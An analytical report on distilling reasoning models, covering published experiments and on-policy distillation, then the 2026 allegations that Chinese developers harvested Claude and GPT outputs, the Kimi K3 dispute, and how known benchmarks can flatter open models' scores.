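Researchers were distilling reasoning models before R1 came out. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported doing so about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning, so the team prompted o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand its summaries into full reasoning, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of these expanded summaries. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, while o1-preview, the version of o1 then on sale, solved 12.

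The student surpassed o1-preview, as claimed in the paper's subtitle, but by only one problem out of 30. Its teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21. The experiment does show that a university group could get a model to o1-preview's level on one mathematics test without working out how OpenAI had trained o1.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and then to 56.7 when they extended its reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0.

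To get the 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer them all, then chose difficult and varied ones. Simpler ways of choosing 1,000 cut the AIME score by around 30 percent on average. The student's base model was also already good, scoring 84.0 on MATH-500. Only 53.6 percent of the answers in the final set were correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by learning the right answers. It seems more likely that it learned from the traces to use what it already knew, by working at length and checking itself.

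A thousand examples probably aren't enough for a student to learn all it can from its teacher, and a smaller student seems to need many more. The R1 student of the same size scored 72.6 on AIME after 800,000 examples, although its teacher was also better. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 7-billion-parameter students on increasingly large datasets. AIME scores rose from 14.3 with 17,000 examples to 29.3 with 114,000, 60.7 with about a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. The team also improved its methods along the way, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole rise.

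Guha and colleagues also ran over 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which choices mattered. In each, they changed one part of the procedure, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared average scores on eight benchmarks. Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers per question raised scores a lot, while removing wrong answers made no significant difference. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on the same benchmarks.

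The last finding matters to followers because the leader's newest model may not be the teacher they need. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model from Lambert's institute, built on the OpenThoughts recipe. Lambert reports that both teams struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher was often a smaller, surprising model. Nobody has explained this well. A trace may help more when it is close to something the student could have written, but the OpenThoughts experiments didn't test that.

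The finished student's lead over DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student on GPQA depends on which score is used for DeepSeek's model. Guha and colleagues report 53.7 for the finished student and 33.2 for DeepSeek's, a lead of 20.5 points. DeepSeek measured its student at 49.1, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. Differences in test settings probably account for most of the discrepancy.

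### What else teachers do

In these experiments, stronger models did more than write answers for students to copy. Guha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write some of the questions, and Huang and colleagues used it to rewrite existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps. Muennighoff and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade Qwen's answers, so that they could drop questions Qwen already got right, and to sort the remaining questions by subject.

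Grading is also useful for RL on tasks that have no single correct answer. To teach R1 which answers people find helpful, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each and kept 66,000 pairs where it clearly favored one answer. Lambert estimates that one such comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. Strong models are also commonly used to clean data. Interconnects describes using many tokens from a strong model to turn existing text into a few good training tokens.

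A student can benefit from this help without imitating the teacher, so outsiders who look only for copied phrases or count the teacher's answers in the training set will miss part of what a follower got from other models. The choice of model matters less here than it does for traces because, according to Interconnects, many models can do the cleaning, though one tends to be best.

### What students don't pick up

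Early evidence suggested that distillation transfers mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned its style and closed little of the gap on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The paper concluded that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or better base models.

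Followers soon had both more data and stronger base models. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens are nearly 30 times the largest amount in that study, and Olmo 3's SFT set has 20 billion, according to Interconnects. The Qwen2.5 models that many students start from are much stronger than the open models of early 2023. Teachers improved as well. Lambert says model-written data only began to work in post-training with GPT-4-class models, because GPT-3.5 wasn't reliable enough to write or check it. Reasoning traces also show a student how to reach an answer, which ChatGPT's short replies mostly did not.

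The old finding about facts has held up better. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples of o1-style mathematical reasoning in English and Chinese. Its score on one set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2, so the careful reasoning it learned carried over beyond mathematics. But its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, went from 10.58 to 10.41, and its score on a Chinese test of factual accuracy fell from 69.08 to 62.65. Mathematics examples could hardly have taught it those facts. Still, a follower who wants a model that knows more about the world has to add that knowledge by means other than a stronger model's reasoning traces, chiefly through pre-training.

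### Why a follower still needs its own RL

SFT on a teacher's text can't replace RL, because RL works on what the student itself writes. In R1's method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's influence on training depends on how its reward compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of the 16 attempts succeed. Subtracting the mean reward, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The teacher's solutions can't replace these attempts because they don't contain the student's mistakes.

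Interconnects notes that generating the attempts uses most of the compute in RL, so a follower can't avoid this step by buying text from someone else. The follower also needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, which Guo and colleagues call the keys to unlocking a base model's potential. Building these for software work is much harder than for school mathematics.

But distillation can make RL far more productive. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A student trained on a teacher's traces will succeed more often, which gives RL successful attempts to reinforce. Lambert thinks distillation helps mainly in this way, during SFT and mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that adds selected data. He thinks it helps most when a follower enters a new field where US laboratories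 are far ahead, such as the research physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. In that case, the first set of examples is only "the start of a long, strenuous process".

Lambert also argues that distillation is becoming less important as laboratories spend more on RL. He doesn't measure the decline, and he has defended open models against the charge that they owe their quality to closed ones, but his argument is plausible. Better SFT examples could improve a model a lot when SFT supplied most of its improvement over the base model, but they would matter less if most of the improvement now comes from RL.

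### How much compute does distillation save?

In the most explicit estimate, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory approach broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A laboratory that wanted only a narrow skill could save much more compute.

The evidence for this is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. From the R1 students, it infers a saving of several times on GPQA and of "multiple orders of magnitude" on MATH. A gap that large reflects differences between the benchmarks more than the effect of distillation, so Epoch AI looks for cases where a model kept its abilities across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters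 than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

Savings in tokens, parameters and compute are different things. The mini models may also be a poor guide to what a follower can do, because OpenAI owns the teachers and can use their full probabilities and hidden traces. Voters may not ask the questions on which small models fail. Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its range of abilities.

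A reasonable guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute a follower needs for its own model severalfold. This excludes the compute that went into the teacher, including the leader's failed experiments. The saving also varies between open models, depending on how much of their training data came from stronger models.

### Teachers that score the student's own text

Ordinary distillation has a weakness with long answers because the student practises continuing its teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd step can lead to text unlike its training examples, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Lambert compares this to a result from imitation learning, in robotics and elsewhere. If a learner only watches an expert, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length, but if it is corrected on its own attempts, the error grows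 only in proportion to the length. He calls this an analogy because the proof doesn't carry over exactly to language models.

*On-policy distillation* provides such corrections. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token in it by

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. Scoring every token gives much more detailed feedback than ordinary RL, which may give one reward for an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens.

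Several developers now use more than one teacher. They train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and in coding, and then combine them in one student. For each prompt s, teacher k gets a weight wₖ(s), the weights add up to 1, and training on the student's own text reduces

L = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ(s) · D(student ‖ teacher k)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities at position t are from that teacher's. Lambert lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek's V4-Pro among the models built this way. It lets many teams work on different skills at once.

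A closed model can't normally be one of these teachers, for the same reasons that it can't be used for strict distillation. The developer has to train the specialists itself, and each may need a great deal of RL. But the specialists may have started from SFT on a closed model's answers, in which case the final student indirectly gets some of the benefit. A model may therefore have benefited from closed models even if its open recipe lists only in-house teachers. That benefit is also harder to measure, because several stages of training separate the closed model's answers from the released model.

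### Can a student pass its teacher?

Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled student can't exceed the model it imitates. This is roughly right for a student that only imitates a single teacher, and their own student stayed well below o1-mini. But the limit doesn't hold once developers choose among the teacher's answers or train the student further.

The table of R1's students contains a mild counterexample. After training on the intermediate R1's examples, V3 scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for the intermediate model. DeepSeek had kept only correct answers, which might explain the higher score, although removing wrong answers didn't help in the OpenThoughts experiments. The difference is also only about one AIME problem, and the two models were nearly level on the other three tests. According to Guo and colleagues, the final RL stage then raised the student's Codeforces rating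 from 1,746 to 2,029, compared with 1,687 for the intermediate teacher.

Lambert writes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point better than its larger model, Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He thinks a follower could also pass a leader it had learned from, though he calls this unlikely. The follower would need a strong base model, good RL and some luck with release dates.

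A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from, but it can sometimes use its own model as the teacher. The coding company Cursor did something similar with Composer 2.5, which it built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Another model detected common bugs in Composer's work and added hints, and training moved Composer toward what it would have written with those hints. This method, which Lambert calls self-distillation, still depends on a person or model that can write the hints.

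## How much do the leading open models owe to closed models' outputs?

A follower gets the savings from distillation only if it trains on a stronger model's outputs. US companies and agencies accuse six Chinese developers of open models of doing this on an industrial scale. The accusation contains three claims: the developer collected a closed model's outputs, it trained a released model on them, and that training produced a measurable share of the model's ability. Account records can show collection. Evidence of training has to come from the developer or the model itself, and measuring the effect requires comparing the model with a similar one trained without the outputs. The public evidence is good on collection, patchy on training and very limited on the effect.

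### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists the counts for all four companies.

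| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers against rubrics, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

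Anthropic's grounds for naming the first three companies are fairly specific. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt is more suspicious than switching models quickly, which any keen customer might do.

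Outsiders can't check the account records, and SCSP describes the counts as the provider's allegations. The counts also cover different periods and only one company's models, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the four developers by their overall reliance on closed models.

Some of these exchanges may never have become training text. US agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, and some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude for grading rather than for writing examples. Still, it is hard to see why a rival developer would want so much worked reasoning except to train or test its own models.

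### From exchanges to tokens

In Interconnects, Lambert converted the Moonshot and MiniMax exchange counts into tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion, most of it MiniMax's. That is 7.5 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's SFT set. Lambert thinks making a set like Olmo 3's ten times larger would be reasonable, and that the amount the two companies collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

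The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. DeepSeek's examples for R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, and at that length the 16.4 million exchanges come to about 88 billion tokens. The amount of distinct material may be even smaller, because MiniMax mostly wanted agentic coding, where one task can take dozens of exchanges that repeat much of the same text.

Developers also discard a lot of what they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only 1.7 percent of the examples they gathered for s1. Moonshot and MiniMax were probably less strict, since s1 was an experiment in using as few examples as possible, but if they had kept the same share, Lambert's total would shrink to between 2.5 and 7 billion tokens.

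The volume of a teacher's outputs is a poor guide to their effect. The s1 student improved greatly with very few examples, while Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a new teacher unexpectedly make the student worse. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its V4 model, and guesses that a small team ran them without much of the company knowing. By his own assumption, though, the exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion in the set that trained R1's students. That many tokens could teach a weak model a lot, so his view is more convincing as a judgement about how much V4's developers could already do for themselves.

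Buying this much text is cheap by the industry's standards. 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from its mid-sized Sonnet models. Lambert argues that a company with more money than chips can get more computing power by buying a closed model's output. His own team needed millions of GPU hours, from a supercomputer and donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. Part of what a follower owes to a closed model may therefore be the computing power it saved by not running an open model instead.

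### The US government's case

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They added StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the four developers Anthropic had named. They also added OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to the models whose outputs were allegedly used. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy.

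The agencies base that phrase on the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication, which is weak support. Scale measures how much a company collected, but whether distillation is the core of its work depends on what else the company does. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use a lot of compute for experiments, which suggests that those two do a lot besides copying. The agencies also say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but not by how much.

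Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service dialogue. StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to develop the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

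The dates in the DeepSeek entry don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, at most three of the twelve were available (GPT-4, GPT-4o and what the agencies call GPT-4 Mini). GPT-5, which is also on the list, came out in August 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may mean the later updates to V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released under the same names. In that case, most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the versions that caused the panic of January 2025. None of the three earlier models is a reasoning model, and the list doesn't include o1, whose hidden reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting.

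NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of data from closed models. Such data would have cost DeepSeek little. At $15 per million tokens, all 4.3 billion tokens in R1's example set would have cost about $65,000. The omission is large only if the true cost includes what US companies spent building the closed models, which is a cost of discovery that a follower's recipe never covered.

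### What DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers

When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text that other people had posted.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero from 15.6 to 77.9, nearly level with the final R1. R1-Zero's post-training used no teacher model's traces, so the result is close to an ablation of teacher data. It doesn't rule out help from AI-written text in the base model's training data. It is also little evidence about R1's writing and general helpfulness, which DeepSeek trained with other examples.

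OpenAI repeated its accusation in February 2026, telling the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil OpenAI's frontier models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). R1 was a year old by then, so OpenAI may well be right about DeepSeek's later conduct even if DeepSeek told the reviewers the truth about R1.

### How China and the industry replied

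China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless on 9 September. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models too.

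This reply defends the practice more than it denies it. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and the agencies allege that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns but not that it directed them.

The ministry is right that the practice isn't only Chinese. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk has admitted his company xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs. Caixin Global reports that on 24 July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Hugging Face hosts them.

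For estimating costs, xAI's case matters more than the argument about double standards. If closed laboratories also learn from one another's outputs, their budgets, like a follower's, understate what it took to build their models.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The most specific dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026 and, at 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open language model to date. Within days Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable while developing K3. He cited information held by US authorities, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* in the Russian news site The Insider. Moonshot denied the accusation, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, which cites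 CNN. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that a new pre-training run takes perhaps three months. K3 also has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot must have been well into pre-training, or finished, when Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5 could have contributed little or nothing to K3's base model.

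Fable 5 could have contributed to K3's post-training. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is quick, as s1 showed. If Anthropic's February account is right, Moonshot also already had a working system for collecting Claude's answers and would only have had to switch it to Fable 5. But RL comes after SFT, so a late change to the SFT data means repeating at least some of the RL. Lambert thinks the timing is too tight and that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

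Evidence since July supports the claim that Moonshot collected closed models' outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. If that was Moonshot, the White House was right that the company had used Fable 5. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

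Lambert and the agencies could both be right. Moonshot may have gathered a lot of Fable 5's output in June and July and used some of it in a last round of SFT, with little effect on the model it released. It may have kept the rest for its next model. Dated versions of the training data would settle the matter, but Moonshot would have to provide them.

The two sides also disagree about RL. The agencies list it among the skills for which Moonshot used American models. Lambert replies that Chinese laboratories can't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable throughout RL, and that model graders are too unreliable to improve it much. He accepts that DeepSeek and others sent Claude grading requests, but thinks the small number suggests they were running trials or collecting data to start training their own graders.

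Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls restrict, and had access to more of them in Thailand, probably for training. If so, access to these chips may explain more of K3's quality than the use of American models' outputs does.

### What does it prove when a model calls itself Claude?

Soon after K3's release, a screenshot circulated of the model introducing itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had earlier gotten Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek's V3 to name OpenAI.

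Lambert explains that a student model trained to predict a teacher's text learns groups of tokens that regularly occur together, including Claude's name. He adds that the student probably picks up the name from Claude's reasoning traces, because Claude's final answers alone would seldom include it.

A model can call itself Claude for other reasons. People post conversations with Claude and ChatGPT on the web, and these end up in pre-training data. A developer may use a public dataset without knowing that another model wrote it, or train on the outputs of an open model that was trained on Claude's. Persistent or leading questions can also make a model claim an identity it normally wouldn't.

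The rule for weighing such evidence is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | trained on Claude) / P(evidence | not trained on Claude).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model was trained directly on Claude's answers, and that 80 percent of models trained this way would sometimes call themselves Claude, compared with 20 percent of other models. The slip is then four times as likely in a model trained on Claude's answers, so seeing it raises the probability of direct training to 80 percent. If web text has led 50 percent of other models to make the same slip, it is only 1.6 times as likely in a model trained on Claude's answers, and seeing it raises the probability to only 62 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the slip was stronger evidence in 2023 than it is now, when the web contains far more AI-written text.

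How often a model calls itself by another model's name, and which name it gives, can strengthen the case that it was trained on that model's outputs. A rate measured over many neutral questions, as in Greenblatt's analysis, is much stronger evidence than a screenshot. ChatGPT is older than Claude and has had far more users, so web text alone should lead a model to call itself ChatGPT more often than Claude. A strong preference for Claude is therefore harder to explain as an accident of web text. Published weights also help, because anyone can run the model without the developer's hidden instructions and measure the probability it gives each name.

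Even if K3 called itself Claude very often, that could not settle the dispute over K3, because data from older Claude models would have the same effect as data from Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot has drawn on Claude models since mid-2025, including Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic counted its 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable 5 existed.

Stylistic fingerprints have similar limits. Investigators compare how often two models use certain phrases, openings or ways of formatting a list, and check whether the suspected student resembles one teacher more than other models. A close match suggests that the student's training data included the teacher's text, but it doesn't show how much ability the student gained, because style transfers so easily, as the early imitations of ChatGPT showed. The lack of a match doesn't rule out training on the teacher's text either, since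 developers can delete the teacher's name from the data and later RL can change how the model writes.

### What Chinese developers have published themselves

A developer's own paper is better evidence of how a model was trained than the finished model's outputs. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

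Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University fine-tuned a Qwen model on a bilingual dataset built from about 5,000 of o1's answers, which GPT-4o mini translated. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A paper from Alibaba is more directly relevant to commercial models. In April 2025 its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

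These papers establish that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and that some disclosed it openly. But the models trained this way in the papers are small, and the skills they learn are narrow. Reuters notes that the process can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. The evidence from a small multilingual Qwen doesn't establish that Alibaba's best model depends on GPT.

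### How much of the ability came from closed models?

People with more information than the public disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official gave a figure.

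The capability gap between Chinese and American models doesn't settle how much the Chinese models owe to closed models' outputs. SCSP estimates the gap from a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 when R1 appeared, and 9 points behind by November 2025. The gap tripled during a year in which, according to the agencies, several of these campaigns were under way, but it might have widened even more without them. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and the same caution applies to the later widening.

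The exchange counts offer weak evidence that what a developer does with closed models' outputs matters more than how many it has. If those outputs were the main source of ability, the companies that collected the most should have caught up first. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the open models that matched leading closed ones in the agentic era came from Moonshot and Z.AI. MiniMax, which had almost four times Moonshot's count, isn't in their table. The evidence is weak because the counts leave out GPT and Gemini.

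The newsletter Interconnected, separate from Lambert's Interconnects, gives a different explanation of which laboratories distil. Its author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026 and found no real equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written training data. Researchers at one laboratory had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. On this account, independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of data, while laboratories inside large companies have much less need to distil because they can draw on data from their parents' businesses.

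The accusation against Alibaba weighs against the second half of that theory, because Alibaba is one of the large companies and its count is more than twice MiniMax's. A closed model's worked solutions to software problems may be useful even to a company with plenty of data, because records of shopping and deliveries are no substitute for them.

The shortage of data still matters for judging how much followers owe to closed models. Without Claude, a developer could pay programmers to write examples, use an open model as the teacher or spend more on RL. It would reach some of the same ability, but later and at greater cost. Claude's contribution is therefore the difference between the model the developer released and the one it would have had by the same date without Claude. That difference is smaller than everything the model learned from Claude's text. Lambert doubts that closed models'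 outputs are a crucial factor in Chinese post-training, and thinks their effect on the time lag would be hard to measure.

A developer could directly measure part of what its model owes to a closed model's outputs. It would train the same base model twice with the same compute, once with the closed model's outputs and once with the best alternative it could get for the same money. The difference in scores on benchmarks whose questions the developer could not have trained on would be the closed model's contribution at that stage of training. Anthropic couldn't run this comparison on another company's model.

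Closed models' outputs probably gave Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba real help with coding and tool use. The requests targeted those skills, and Lambert considered Claude an especially valuable teacher for agentic work at the time. The case that these outputs account for most of the three companies' progress is weak. DeepSeek seems to have relied on closed models least for mathematical reasoning in R1, where R1-Zero provides a direct check, and nobody has published enough to judge V4.

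This debt may become easier to measure if US companies manage to block the six developers from using their models. Interconnected expects a temporary setback while the developers find or build other sources of data, with the independent laboratories affected most. If distillation is the core of their strategy, their lag behind the closed models should instead grow with each new release and stay large.

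## How much do known benchmarks help followers and flatter their results?

Every capability lag in the earlier sections comes from benchmark scores, and followers know most of those benchmarks before they start training. A follower can use a published benchmark to learn what to build and to check whether it has succeeded. That saves research and leads to a better model. But developers can also choose their training data, tasks or reported results to score well. This *benchmark targeting* can make a weaker model look equal to the leader's.

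Open models lag about four months further behind on benchmarks with private questions than on public ones. Benchmark targeting probably explains part of that difference, but the two groups of tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

### What a follower gets from a published test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of about 500 real software problems that OpenAI published. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and automated tests check whether its changes fix the fault. A laboratory that works on this skill before such a test exists has to decide what counts as success, collect problems and build a grader. A follower can download the results of that work. It can then make thousands of similar problems from other projects and use automated tests as the reward in RL, which really does make a model better at repairing software.

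A good test also makes experiments more informative. Without one, researchers may drop a good method because nobody noticed the improvement.

Leaders also publish how they run tests, so followers don't have to invent every method themselves. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Moonshot had Kimi K3 condense its accumulated text whenever the text reached 300,000 tokens, a strategy that Anthropic describes in its model documentation. This raised the model's score slightly, from 90.4 to 91.2, according to Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

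Nobody has measured how much research work benchmarks save in total. Closed laboratories also use one another's tests, so every laboratory benefits except the first to work on a skill.

### How a score can run ahead of ability

The most ordinary way to benefit from a known benchmark is to train on tasks that resemble it. In one of the distillation experiments described earlier, researchers fine-tuned a model on the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. Testing it on the 2024 problems would be fair, because it hasn't seen them. But a high score would mainly show that it can do AIME problems, and it might be much weaker at other mathematics.

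Questions can also leak into the training data. The SWE-bench problems come from 12 popular projects on GitHub, where anyone can read the programmers' fixes, so a developer who collects code from the web may pick up the answers without meaning to. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark's problems and can solve 60 percent of the rest by itself. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent.

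Selective reporting can make a model look better without changing the model. A developer runs many tests and publishes the ones on which its model does well, or runs its own model with more favorable settings than its rivals got.

Cruder ways of raising benchmark scores have become less useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that laboratories used to train on the test itself, or on the narrow task it covered. He thinks benchmarks now collectively measure real abilities, and he quotes an OpenAI employee who says that many customers keep their own private tests. Developers can still favour what benchmarks measure, which tends to be performance on shallow tasks rather than deep ones.

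### DeepSeek V4 on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where a statistical model called item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the AI models are the students. The probability that model i solves task j is

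pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew trend lines through the leading US and Chinese models, and they run roughly eight months apart.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about three. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

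The gaps were much wider on some tests than on others:

| Test (percent solved) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
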